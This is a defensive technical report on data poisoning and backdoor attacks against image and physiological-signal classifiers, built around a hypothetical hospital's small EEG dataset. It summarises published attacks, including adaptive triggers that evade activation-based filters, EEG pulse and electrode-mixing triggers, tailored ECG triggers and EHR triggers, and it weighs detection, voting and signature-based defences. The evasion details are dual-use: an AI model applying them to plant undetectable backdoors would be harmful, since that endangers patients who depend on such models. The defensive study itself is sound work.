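The Dogfish result may also overstate the risk, since the attacker could give the 2,048 features any values, whether or not a photograph could produce them, but 18 poisoned images were enough to raise the error to 5%. Dogfish is nine times the size of the hospital's dataset, where the same 3% share of poison would be six EEG recordings, which one patient could supply. If the error also rose from 1.3% to 8%, the hospital would see about three mistakes on its 40 test recordings instead of none or one.

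### Removing the separation in a network's activations

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE all assume that poisoned and honest records with the same label produce clearly different activations. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker who controls only some of the training data can remove that difference.

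In one such attack, some images contain the trigger but keep their correct labels, so the network can't rely on the trigger alone. It has to combine the trigger with the image's ordinary features, so its activations for poisoned and clean images become more alike. The trigger also varies between images, which keeps the poisoned ones from forming a single group.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 150 falsely labelled images, or 0.3% of the data. The table compares an ordinary patch trigger with their adaptive version. SCAn is another filter that looks for two groups within a class.

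| Filter | Ordinary patch, poison caught | Ordinary patch, attack success | Adaptive patch, poison caught | Adaptive patch, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.9% | – | 97.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 98.0% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 93.1% |
| Activation clustering | 100% | 1.1% | 0% | 97.5% |
| SCAn | 99.1% | 1.0% | 0% | 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 0.8% | 0% | 94.8% |

SPECTRE had caught at least 96% of the poison in each of the six older attacks that Qi and colleagues tried. The adaptive attack still left some difference between the poisoned and clean images, which Qi and colleagues found by using their knowledge of which images were poisoned to draw the best boundary between the two groups. A better filter might find that difference, but it would have to do so without knowing which images were poisoned.

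This attack would be harder to carry out on a small dataset. The adaptive patch needed two correctly labelled images with the trigger for every falsely labelled one. At that ratio, adding six false labels to the hospital's data would require tampering with 18 recordings, or 9% of the total. Comparing just one of the altered files with its original would reveal the tampering.

### When a trigger is also an ordinary feature

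A better filter can't catch every poisoned record. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that nothing in the data alone distinguishes a backdoor trigger from any other feature. They added hats to photographs of cats without changing the labels, and a model trained on these photographs tended to label any picture with a hat as a cat. The model would have learned the same rule from a dataset in which many of the cats happened to wear hats.

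Suppose six of the hospital's "no seizure" recordings contain a faint hum at the frequency of the mains supply. The recordings are poisoned if an attacker added the hum, but not if an old amplifier produced it. The files could be identical in both cases, and a model trained on them would learn the same rule, so no calculation on the files can determine where the hum came from.

Backdoors of this kind also arise without an attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary image classifier label it "tennis ball", whatever else is in the picture. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports that models trained on clean data have natural counterparts to most kinds of planted backdoor. Finding a working trigger in a model therefore doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the records.

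*Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026) proves a related result for control systems, which use sensor data to steer machinery. If the attacker can alter the unprotected data at will, any detector that accepts some clean dataset must also accept some poisoned one. Adding sensor channels doesn't help, and neither does knowing how many the attacker can reach. The defender needs outside information, such as a long enough stretch of data from a time without attacks.

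#### Voting instead of filtering

Khaddaj and colleagues point out that every defence must assume something about the attack or the clean data. One option is to assume that the features a model needs occur in more records than the attacker can control. In a certified defence based on this assumption, the team trains separate models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote, without removing any records.

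The hospital could divide its 20 patients into five fixed groups of four and train one model on each. An attacker who controls one patient's data can then change at most one vote. If all five models agree on a new recording, the answer is safe against an attacker who controls any two patients' data, because at least three votes would remain. A four-to-one vote is safe against an attacker who controls one patient's data, and a three-to-two vote isn't safe. If one clinic supplied four of the patients, the team could put them in the same group and limit the clinic to one vote.

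This guarantee doesn't depend on recognising the poison, but each model is now trained on just 40 recordings of four people. Khaddaj and colleagues note that such methods lose a lot of accuracy and can guarantee protection against only very few poisoned records, because many useful features are rare. If only one patient had a particular form of epilepsy, only one of the five models would be trained on it, and the other four would outvote that model just as they would outvote a poisoned one.

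#### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues prefer to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature's strength as

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

where g(k) is how confidently, on average, a model gives a record with that feature its training label when k of the training records share the feature. An effective trigger must be strong at some point, because a model that has never seen it ignores it and a model that has seen enough of it obeys.

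To estimate these strengths, they trained 100,000 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 for each of eight attacks. They removed the highest-scoring 10% of images, or 20% in one case. Accuracy on images with the trigger was between 11% and 76% before filtering and between 83% and 85% afterwards. The filtered results were within a percentage point of the accuracy on clean images, which had fallen by two or three points.

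The hospital could fit a simple classifier 100,000 times. But Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because each extra picture quickly improves a model's accuracy on that breed. A rare epilepsy would be a strong feature for the same reason, so the filter might remove that patient's record before any poisoned ones.

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) gives more reason for optimism about detection. It proves that a poisoned record can't be exchangeable with clean ones, and describes a statistical test that raised few false alarms in experiments. This is compatible with the argument about hats, because the test needs some clean data for comparison. For instance, verified recordings from the old amplifier would show whether it had always hummed. Nobody yet knows how much clean data such a test needs.

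### How small a change any filter can detect

Some changes are too small to detect, even with a perfect description of honest records. Suppose a measurement is normally distributed in honest recordings, with a known mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and poisoning raises it by 0.3. A value of x is then exp(0.3x − 0.045) times as likely in a poisoned recording as in an honest one. This ratio rises with x, so by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test based on this measurement can beat a single cut-off.

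A 5% false-alarm rate requires a cut-off of 1.645, which is 1.345 standard deviations above the mean of the poisoned recordings. Only 8.9% of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so the best possible filter catches about 9% of the poisoned recordings. With six poisoned recordings among 200, it would flag about ten clean recordings and probably miss all six poisoned ones.

This calculation assumes that the team knows which measurement the attacker changed. If the attacker could have changed any combination of several independent features, the natural test is the squared distance from the centre, which adds up the random variation in all of them. The table shows the share of poisoned records caught at a 5% false-alarm rate.

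| Size of the shift, in standard deviations | Known direction | Unknown direction, 5 features | Unknown direction, 95 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 26% | 10% | 6% |
| 3 | 91% | 62% | 16% |

In the first row, the filter does hardly better than flagging 5% of the records at random if the team doesn't know the direction of the shift. A shift of three standard deviations is easy to detect in a known direction, but with 95 features and an unknown direction, the filter misses five out of six poisoned records. Real filters would do worse because they have to estimate the mean and spread from a few patients.

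Pooling records helps if the team already has a group to test. The average of m independent recordings has a standard deviation √m times smaller than that of a single recording, so shifting every recording by 0.3 standard deviations shifts the average by 0.3√m of its own standard deviations. If a clinic altered all 40 of its recordings this way, a test of their average would detect the shift 60% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take 69 recordings.

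Similar recordings weaken this advantage. If half the variation is between patients and the clinic's 40 recordings come from four people, the test detects the change only 20% of the time. A positive result also can't show whether an attacker or a different amplifier caused the change.

Pooling is almost useless when most of the recordings are clean. If six of the 200 recordings are poisoned, the overall average shifts by only 0.009. Detecting that shift 80% of the time would take about 76,000 independent recordings, with the same 3% poisoned. An attacker who spreads a few faint changes across many patients is therefore very hard to catch by comparing averages.

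Filters based on activations may have a better chance of detecting such changes, because a network also pools records during training.

### What stealth costs the attacker

Poison that is harder to detect usually does less harm. Qi and colleagues measured this using a trigger blended faintly into the whole image. They kept the number of falsely labelled images with the trigger at 150 and varied how many correctly labelled images contained it.

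| Correctly labelled images with the trigger | Attack success without a filter | Poison that SPECTRE caught | Attack success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0% | 78.2% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

The last two attacks did slightly better after filtering than before, presumably because training runs vary. With 200 correctly labelled images, SPECTRE detected none of the poison. The backdoor's success rate was only about a sixth lower than the original, and it still worked about three-quarters of the time. Adding more poison didn't solve the problem, because with 1,000 falsely labelled images the filters began to detect them again.

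A defender can also repair a model after training. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) argue in *Pick your Poison* that using more poison makes an attack harder to undo but easier to detect. With trusted data equal to 1% of CIFAR-10, they repaired models poisoned by six attacks, including both adaptive attacks by Qi and colleagues, and lost at most 2% accuracy. That 1% was 500 images, but 1% of the hospital's data would be two recordings, which is unlikely to be enough.

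Many of the poisoned records in a clean-label attack can be unnecessary. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) looked for the smallest part of a set of 500 poisoned images that still made an attack work. When they trained a network from scratch, the attack needed only 8% of the images, because small changes could rarely give an image the right influence on training. The effective images didn't have the highest losses, so a filter that removes high-loss images would mostly have removed clean ones. When they trained only the last layer of a pretrained network, about 90% of the poisoned images contributed. A hospital with 200 recordings is more likely to use a pretrained network, and so to face the version of the attack in which more of the poisoned data contributes.

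Success also depends heavily on the target. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 900 attacks on 100 photographs of aeroplanes, trying to make a model misclassify each photograph as each of nine other things. Poisoning 1% of the training data succeeded in 79% of trials on average, but 59% of the attacks succeeded in all eight trials and 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of trials.

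The photographs that clean models had trouble learning were the most vulnerable. Xu and colleagues trained 100 clean models and recorded how often they classified each photograph correctly throughout training. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time for the aeroplanes most often classified correctly, compared with 94% for those least often classified correctly. A finished model's confidence didn't predict this difference. Their attacker knew the training data and method, and they note that attacks built on a stand-in model do much worse.

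If the pattern holds for EEG, the easiest targets would be patients whose recordings are hard to classify, such as the one with a rare epilepsy. A filter is also more likely to remove that patient's clean recordings, which would make the patient even harder to classify. The hospital probably couldn't use the score to decide whom to protect, though, because it has only 100 recordings per label. On a dataset with 500 images per class, the score no longer predicted which targets were vulnerable, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the small number of examples.

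## Subtle changes to real EEG, ECG and other recordings

Few people could tell by looking whether a faint pulse in an EEG trace came from the patient, the equipment or an attacker. Researchers have planted working backdoors using such pulses and other small changes to signals and hospital records. They mostly measured how well the attacks worked and rarely tried to find the altered records, so estimates of what a filter could catch come mainly from calculations based on the published settings.

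### A weak pulse from one person

In *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2020) attacked models that turn brain signals into commands, for example to spell words or steer a wheelchair. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2021) credit them with the first poisoning attack on such systems. Only three of the 16 attack studies on physiological signals in that review involved poisoning. Most of the others altered signals after training.

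The experiments used three public datasets. Each record was a trial, one to two seconds of EEG recorded after a cue.

| Dataset | People | What the model predicts | Trials per person | Frequencies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERN | 16 | Whether a spelling system has just made an error | 340 | 1–40 Hz |
| Motor imagery | 14 | Whether the person is imagining moving the right hand or both feet | 160 | 8–30 Hz |
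| P300 | 8 | Whether the image just flashed was the target | about 3,300 | 1–40 Hz |

Meng, Huang and colleagues picked one person at random and added a 20-millisecond pulse every 0.2 seconds to that person's trials. They gave all the altered trials the label they wanted the model to produce, mixed them with clean trials from other people, and tested the model on someone whose trials were not used in training. The altered trials equalled about 10% of the clean training data, or roughly 220 trials for ERN, 160 for motor imagery and 580 for P300.

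The table gives attack success for EEGNet, a small neural network designed for EEG, and for logistic regression on traditional EEG features. Each cell lists results for a weak, a medium and a strong pulse.

| Dataset | Pulse height, in standard deviations of the signal | EEGNet | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERN | 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.3 | 17% / 77% / 91% | 50% / 87% / 96% |
| Motor imagery | 0.5 / 1 / 1.5 | 14% / 56% / 87% | 4% / 20% / 38% |
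| P300 | 0.001 / 0.005 / 0.01 | 6% / 98% / 98% | 96% / 99% / 99% |

These models were not good at their real tasks. EEGNet's accuracy on clean trials was about 65%, yet it assigned the attacker's chosen label to around 90% or more of the trials with the strong pulse. Poisoning usually changed clean accuracy by no more than a few points, but the weakest P300 pulse lowered EEGNet's from 67% to 56% and logistic regression's from 64% to 48%. The pulse mostly had no effect on models trained only on clean data, although the strong one caused a larger network to misclassify 28% of ERN trials.

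The attack also worked with less poisoned data. With EEGNet, poisoned trials equal to 6% of the training data gave an average success rate of 60% on ERN and motor imagery, and 1%, which was still nearly 60 trials, gave 80% on P300.

The attack also still worked after a common processing step in which software subtracts the average of all electrodes from each one. This step would erase a pulse that was identical on every electrode, so Meng, Huang and colleagues tried adding the pulse to only some of them. Using a tenth of the electrodes often worked as well as using all of them, and for logistic regression on motor imagery it raised the attack's success rate from 26% to 87%.

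They tested no filter and left defences to future work. They argued that the altered trials would be hard to notice because users seldom look at raw EEG and can't easily judge by eye whether it is valid. They also pointed out that an attacker could publish a poisoned dataset and learn from download forms who was using it.

### What the pulse does to the signal

A pulse of height a that is present for a fraction d of the time has a variance of a²d(1 − d). For the medium ERN pulse, a is 0.2 standard deviations and d is 10%, which gives 0.0036. If the pulse is unrelated to the EEG, it raises the EEG's variance by about 0.36%.

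That change is far too small for a check on signal strength to detect. A 1.3-second trial at 128 samples per second has 166 samples, so its measured variance would vary by 11% by chance even if the samples were independent, and neighbouring EEG samples are not. Averaging the variance over all 220 poisoned trials would reduce the chance variation only to about 0.7%, still twice the effect. Differences between people's skulls and electrodes cause much larger variation. If the software rescales each trial to a standard deviation of one, the change in variance disappears.

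A check on extreme values also fails, because the pulse can raise a trial's highest value by at most 0.2 standard deviations, and the highest of 166 ordinary values is typically two to three standard deviations above the mean.

#### After band-pass filtering

Band-pass filtering, which removes frequencies outside a chosen range, can make the pulse larger relative to the rest of the recording. Raw EEG often contains large, slow drifts from sweat or shifting electrodes, mostly below 1 Hz, and filtering removes most of this drift. It keeps most of the pulse, which repeats five times a second and so has its energy at 5 Hz and multiples of 5 Hz. About 89% of the pulse's variance falls between 1 and 40 Hz, and about 63% between 8 and 30 Hz.

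If drift makes up 96% of the raw variance, removing it leaves a signal with a fifth of the original standard deviation. A pulse that was 0.2 standard deviations high is then one standard deviation high, and it adds 8% to the variance instead of 0.36%.

This probably explains why a pulse of only 0.005 standard deviations worked 98% of the time on the P300 data. Meng, Huang and colleagues attribute the very different pulse heights to differences in the size of the raw signals. If the band-passed P300 signal had only a hundredth of the raw standard deviation, the pulse would be half a standard deviation high in the data the model learned from. A hospital should therefore check both the processed signal and the raw file.

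### Averaging suspect trials

Averaging can reveal a pattern too faint to find in any single trial. Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2024) warn attackers in *Active Poisoning* that a simple average of many poisoned trials may expose a fixed trigger. Averaging works best if the trigger pulse always starts at the same moment, because the EEG then partly cancels out while the pulse stays the same size.

If the timing of the pulses varies between trials, as it did in some of these attacks, averaging largely cancels them out too. The team can average the trials' spectra instead. A spectrum gives the signal's strength at each frequency, which doesn't depend on when the pulses started, so evenly spaced peaks at 5, 10, 15 and 20 Hz would build up above the background.

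The table gives estimates of how many poisoned trials a team would have to average for the pulse to stand three standard errors above chance variation. The estimates are calculated, not test results, and assume one-second trials from one electrode, a signal spread evenly up to 40 Hz, and a team that already knows the pulse's shape and period.

| Pulse height, in standard deviations of the band-passed signal | Increase in variance | Trials needed, same timing (average of traces) | Trials needed, varying timing (average of spectra) |
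|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3% | 35 | 3,100 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 6 | 80 |
| 1 | 8% | 2 | 5 |

The 220 poisoned ERN trials would be plenty to detect the larger pulses, but not the smallest one when its timing varies. Using several electrodes would somewhat reduce the number of trials needed. Not knowing the period would increase it, because the team would have to search many frequencies and would find some peaks by chance.

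The team also has to average the right recordings. If only six of 100 "no seizure" recordings contain the pulse, its peaks in the overall average are 6% of their full height, and reaching the same certainty takes about 280 times as many recordings. Averaging separately by patient, site and label makes more sense.

The pulse is much easier to detect in long recordings than in short trials. If the hospital's recordings last ten minutes and the pulse runs throughout, its energy at 5 Hz falls into a very narrow band. Even the smallest pulse in the table would then produce a peak about 19 times as strong as the background, so the spectrum of a single recording would be enough to reveal it. An attacker could avoid this by adding the pulse for only a few seconds or by making it irregular, but the model would then have a shorter or less consistent pattern to learn from.

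#### Harmless signals that look similar

Several harmless signals also have peaks at these frequencies. Theta rhythms cover 4 to 8 Hz, and alpha rhythms are centred near 10 Hz. These rhythms usually form broad humps, whereas a regular pulse makes narrow, evenly spaced peaks. One-second trials are too short to show the difference clearly.

Flashing lights are harder to rule out. According to Wu and colleagues, the brain responds to a steady flicker of roughly 3.5 to 75 Hz at the same frequency. It often responds at multiples of that frequency too, so an experiment that flashed an image every 0.2 seconds could produce the same row of peaks as the pulse. Heartbeats can also produce regular peaks when scalp electrodes pick up the heart's electrical activity. At 75 beats a minute, these peaks fall at multiples of 1.25 Hz, including 5, 10 and 15 Hz, although natural changes in heart rate blur them.

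Band-pass filtering up to 40 Hz should remove most mains hum, which is at 50 or 60 Hz. A pulse that is present exactly 10% of the time also has no energy at 50 Hz. Pumps, stimulators and faulty amplifiers are more likely to be mistaken for an attack, because they can also produce regular pulses. A suspicious peak therefore doesn't prove tampering, but it is a reason to check which machine made the recording.

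### Wrong labels and a single source

In the original attack, the labels may have been an easier clue than the pulse. All 160 altered motor-imagery trials came from one person and were labelled "both feet", whereas everyone else had 80 trials with each label. A table of labels by person would have shown this immediately.

Many of the new labels were also wrong. The motor-imagery volunteer had imagined moving the right hand in half of the trials, so half of the new labels were wrong. In the P300 experiment, only one of six images was the target, so about five-sixths of the new "target" labels were wrong if the altered trials were a random sample.

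A provisional model trained only on other people's recordings could check this. If it classifies 67% of each P300 class correctly, its predictions should match about 67% of an honest person's labels but only 39% of the poisoned person's. At 63% accuracy on motor imagery, the figures would be 63% and 50%. The motor imagery gap is less convincing evidence of poisoning, because some honest people's brain signals are so hard to classify that a model does little better than chance.

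Counting labels would be less useful to the hospital, because many patients may have no seizure during a short recording, and a patient with ten "no seizure" recordings is ordinary. But if an attacker relabelled recordings that contain an obvious seizure, a neurologist could spot the false labels without noticing the pulse.

#### Spreading the poison across people

Later attacks removed the first of these clues. Jiang, Meng and colleagues took poisoned trials from several people and chose the ones most likely to plant the backdoor. They used four EEG datasets with 7 to 16 people each and poisoned 5% of the training trials. Every altered trial originally belonged to the other class, so its new label was wrong. The table gives average attack success for three neural networks.

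| How the attacker chose trials | EEGNet | DeepCNN | ShallowCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 83% | 68% | 27% |
| Isolated trials, far from their nearest neighbour | 87% | 83% | 51% |
| Typical trials, near the centre of a cluster | 89% | 86% | 58% |
| Trials that a provisional model classified most confidently | 91% | 87% | 46% |
| Isolated and confidently classified trials | 93% | 89% | 62% |

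Jiang, Meng and colleagues did not test whether a filter could find these trials, but some of the ways of choosing trials should make filtering easier. If a model is very sure of a trial's class, its prediction will strongly contradict the new label, so a filter based on out-of-fold predictions would rank that trial among the most suspicious. A filter based on nearest-neighbour distance flags isolated trials first. An attacker who expected either filter might do better with typical trials, which reduced attack success only slightly on average.

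One of the datasets had only nine people with 144 trials each. With eight people's data used for training, poisoning 5% meant altering about 58 trials. When those trials were chosen at random, the attack success rate was 97% for EEGNet, 62% for DeepCNN and 5% for ShallowCNN, so the result depended more on the model than on the amount of poison.

The trigger's shape also mattered. On the same dataset, replacing the regular pulse with a random pattern of pulses raised ShallowCNN's figure from 5% to 85%. Both triggers have the same variance, but the random one has no evenly spaced peaks in its spectrum, so it is harder to find by looking for a regular rhythm. Averaging the traces could still reveal it if the pattern is identical in every trial and starts at the same time.

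Ordinary data augmentation, such as adding noise to trials or shifting their frequencies, had little effect on these attacks. Further training on clean, labelled trials from the new user helped more. For the last strategy in the table, it lowered EEGNet's average attack success rate from 93% to 68%, but the backdoor was still dangerous.

#### A trigger with no added signal

*Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Meng, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses a trigger that mixes signals between electrodes. It adds random amounts of the other electrodes' signals to each affected signal, in the same proportions in every poisoned trial. This changes how the electrodes vary together without creating a peak at any particular frequency.

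The researchers relabelled 5% of the training trials. When models were trained on many people's data and classified a new person's, attacks succeeded between 90% and nearly 100% of the time. Results were more mixed when each model was trained and tested on one person's data.

| Dataset | Approximate poisoned trials in one person's training set | Attack success, neural networks | Attack success, logistic regression |
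|---|---|---|---|
| ERN | 14 of 272 | 41–81% | 94% |
| Motor imagery, four classes | 23 of 461 | 51–92% | 96% |
| P300 | 132 of 2,640 | 91–97% | 75% |

The ERN result is among the most relevant to a hospital with 200 recordings, because it suggests that altering about 14 of them can be enough to poison a model, and that a simple classifier is not necessarily safer than a neural network. However, the test trials came from the same person as the training trials, so the trigger was not tested on someone else's EEG. Poisoning also doesn't explain all of the logistic regression figure, because the trigger worked on a clean version of that model 39% of the time.

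This attack may be easier to detect than it sounds. The paper's examples of nearly identical signals before and after mixing come from a separate attack on finished models, which used a carefully optimised mixture. The backdoor used random proportions with a stated variance of 0.05. With 56 electrodes of equal strength, mixing would add up to 2.8 times (56 × 0.05) an affected electrode's original variance, which a basic check on signal strength would catch. If 0.05 was the standard deviation, the increase would be only 14%, which could easily pass as normal variation.

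### Triggers tailored to each record

Averaging works only if the poisoned records have something in common. In *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to design a different trigger for each record. They alternated between training this network and training a classifier, so the triggers became more effective as the classifier learned to respond to them. They limited each trigger to 10% of the record's range, and the average change was only about 2%.

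Two of the 13 datasets contained ECGs. In the version of the attack where the victim trains a new model on poisoned data, 10% of the records had triggers and false labels.

| Dataset | Accuracy without poison | Accuracy with poison | Success, tailored trigger | Success, mains-like noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG5000 (5,000 heartbeats) | 94–95% | 89–90% | 84–89% | 75–76% |
| ECG (200 recordings) | 86–87% | 82–83% | 81–84% | 77–80% |

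The second dataset is the same size as the hospital's. With ten-fold cross-validation on all 200 recordings, each training set would have 180, about 18 of them poisoned. The attacker had an important advantage, though, because the trigger-designing network was trained on the same dataset. The loss of about four or five points of accuracy is noticeable in principle, but on 40 test recordings it would mean only two extra mistakes.

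On the small dataset, the mains-like noise did almost as well as the tailored triggers, even though it needed no design. An attacker could therefore use a kind of interference that technicians see every day. A notch filter, which removes a narrow band of frequencies around the mains frequency, might remove both the harmless hum and the trigger, but Jiang, Ma and colleagues did not test this.

In tests on the small ECG dataset, three ways of repairing the finished model lowered the success rate of the mains-like noise by 30 to 77 percentage points, but lowered that of the tailored triggers by only 3 to 8 points. None of the three identifies poisoned records.

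#### Electronic health records

Changes to hospital records have to be hidden differently, because a patient's height shouldn't vary from hour to hour and a weight measured once shouldn't have 48 readings. Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, designed a trigger that respects both constraints. They used intensive-care records of 21,139 patients, with 17 measurements tracked over 48 hours, to predict which patients would die.

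For each measurement, the researchers drew a random series of changes that rose and fell over time in the same way as the real data. They added the same changes to every poisoned record, left missing values missing, and switched the labels from survival to death. With up to 5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded about 97% of the time on average across logistic regression and two kinds of neural network. Performance on clean records stayed about the same.

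Joe and colleagues judged the trigger hard to detect because it looked natural on a plot and had a small Mahalanobis distance, but they did not run a detector on the records. They scaled the changes in each measurement to a distance of 2, whereas a random series of 48 values typically has a distance of about 6.9.

However, the changes add up across the 17 measurements. Suppose the data are complete and normally distributed, and the team knows exactly how each measurement varies over time. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a distance filter that looks at one measurement would catch about a tenth of the poisoned records, while one that adds up the squared distances for all 17 would catch about half. In the real data, 57% of values were missing and the attackers did not change those, so the filter would catch fewer. A study with a few hundred patients also couldn't estimate all the variances and covariances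 accurately.

### When every label is correct

All these attacks used false labels for at least some of the poisoned records. A clean-label attack on the hospital might instead add a faint trigger to six genuine "no seizure" recordings, each from a different patient. A neurologist would agree with every label, and a good provisional model would predict the same ones. No patient would have an unusual mix of labels, and at most one in ten of the recordings in any patient's average would be altered.

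The remaining evidence is in the signal and in how a model responds to it. A regular pulse might still produce a sharp peak in a long recording, and a network that had learned the trigger might respond to the six recordings in the same unusual way. Looking for a peak would miss a tailored or irregular trigger, and a network with only six examples might not learn the trigger well enough to show that response. If the change were below the general detection limit, the team would have to compare the file with the original from the EEG machine.

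It is unclear how dangerous such an attack would be. The EEG and ECG experiments don't establish whether a handful of correctly labelled recordings could plant a backdoor, and clean-label attacks usually need more poison. Adding the trigger to "no seizure" recordings that already look typical also does little to make the model rely on it.

### Tests of detection on signals

Research on defences is still well behind research on attacks. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (Bagley, Rose and colleagues, July 2026), a review of security in neurotechnology, concludes that work on security lags significantly behind the devices. It recommends borrowing existing methods from computer security and machine learning while the field catches up.

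*TrojanTime* reports one of the few relevant tests, on the ECG5000 dataset. Its defence isolates the records with the strongest activations and makes the network unlearn them. Averaged over two networks and three triggers, this lowered attack success from 75% to 15%, while accuracy stayed at about 93%. Against a trigger resembling mains interference, attack success in one of the networks fell only from 75% to 42%.

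The same defence was unreliable on very small datasets. On one with 20 training records, average attack success fell from 93% to 53%, but in one case it rose from 60% to 90%. On another small dataset, accuracy fell from 84% to 54%. The study attributes some of the failures to having only about 20 training records, which leaves very few bad ones to unlearn. It doesn't report what share of the isolated records were poisoned. The attack altered a finished model using data from elsewhere, so this was not a direct test of screening a poisoned training set.

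#### Filters that score whole records

In a broader comparison, Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TIMEGUARD*, adapted 13 existing defences to forecasting, where a model predicts the next values in several series at once. They tested the defences on road traffic, weather and electrical transformer data. The standard attack altered 3% of time points in 30% of the channels.

Each defence received a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 roughly means no net benefit. The table gives results on traffic data for a fixed random trigger and for BackTime, an attack that tailors its trigger to the data. TED and TED++ are other filters that score whole samples.

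| Defence | Rating, fixed trigger | Rating, BackTime |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| TED | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| TED++ | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| PDB, which needs some clean data | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| TimeGuard | 0.87 | 0.81 |

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the first three filters failed because most channels in a poisoned sample were clean and diluted the evidence from the poisoned ones. When they compared channels separately, clean and poisoned channels differed sharply in the distances between neighbouring samples. Two defences based on training loss also failed, with an average rating just below 0.5, because the network soon fitted poisoned samples as well as it fitted clean ones.

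Nguyen and colleagues' own method, TimeGuard, starts training on the channels and time periods that look most reliable, then gradually adds more, instead of deleting whole samples. It needs no verified data, but they didn't test it on EEG or ECG, and it was designed for forecasting, which differs from diagnosis.

The dilution problem probably applies to EEG too, since a pulse at a tenth of the electrodes was enough for an attack to succeed. The hospital could score each electrode separately, but with 19 electrodes it would have 3,800 scores to check instead of 200, and a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of clean scores would flag about 190.

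#### Tampering with live readings

Some studies with high detection rates address a different problem, that of finding false readings as they arrive from a patient's monitor. In *Patient-Specific Spatio-Temporal False Data Injection Attack Detection for IoMT*, Alkhammash, Ghaleb and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one person's clean readings to predict that person's next vital signs. They trained a second model to recognise attacks from the differences between predicted and actual readings.

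| Detector | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Personal model | 3.6% |
| Principal component analysis | 9.2% |
| Isolation forest | 35.1% |

The personal model had an F1 score of 94.3%, 34 points higher than the other two. But it started with readings known to be clean, and the second model trained on simulated attacks. All the readings came from one person, and Alkhammash and colleagues leave testing on other patients to future work. A hospital screening an existing dataset may have neither a clean baseline for each patient nor examples of the attack.

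Comparing a patient's new recordings with older ones could be useful if the hospital trusts the older ones. A regular 5 Hz pulse that appears only in the new recordings would be more suspicious than a difference between two patients. But a new amplifier, drug or illness could also change the signal, so the team would need to know what else had changed between the recordings.

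## Checking where records came from and who supplied them

Changing a file makes it differ from its original, even if the change is too faint for any statistical filter to detect. A team can therefore check a recording that looks normal if it can compare the file with the original or show that nobody has changed it. If the team knows who supplied each recording, it can also test one contributor's recordings as a group.

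### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a recording of any length into 64 characters, and changing a single sample completely changes the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the hospital hashes an EEG recording as soon as it ends and gets the same hash six months later, the file is unchanged.

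A hash stored next to a recording offers little protection, because someone who alters the recording can replace the hash too. A digital signature prevents this. The signer creates it by combining the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce a new one.

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US agency wrote with the FBI and cyber security agencies in the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends signing the original data and having each person who revises them sign the revision. It also recommends an append-only log, to which people can add entries but not change old ones. For the hospital, this could work as follows:

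1. The technician's workstation signs a hash of the raw recording.
2. The neurologist signs the label together with that hash, so that nobody can change the label or attach it to another recording.
3. Whoever processes the recording signs the new file, the hash of the old one and the version of the software used.
4. The training software checks every signature and stops if one doesn't match.

These signatures prove that nobody has changed the data since signing, provided the keys are still secret. They prove nothing about what happened earlier.

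| Tampering | Do the signatures expose it? |
|---|---|
| Someone adds a pulse to a signed recording in the archive | Yes |
| Someone flips a label after the neurologist signs it | Yes |
| The neurologist signs a false label | No, but they identify who signed it |
| The technician adds a pulse before signing | No, but they identify who signed it |
| The processing software adds a pulse | Only if the team reruns a trusted version and compares the results |
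| A patient gives a false medical history | No |

Cryptography can protect a dataset on its way to the buyer, but even when the source is trusted, the buyer can't be sure that nobody poisoned the data beforehand. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), of Germany's federal office for information security, make this point in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*.

A file's hash also changes after harmless edits that leave the EEG identical, such as removing a patient's name from the header. The hospital can avoid this by hashing the signal separately from the header. Hashing is less useful for a dataset that already exists, because a hash made today can't show whether someone changed the records earlier.

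### An attack on labels and a defence based on hashes

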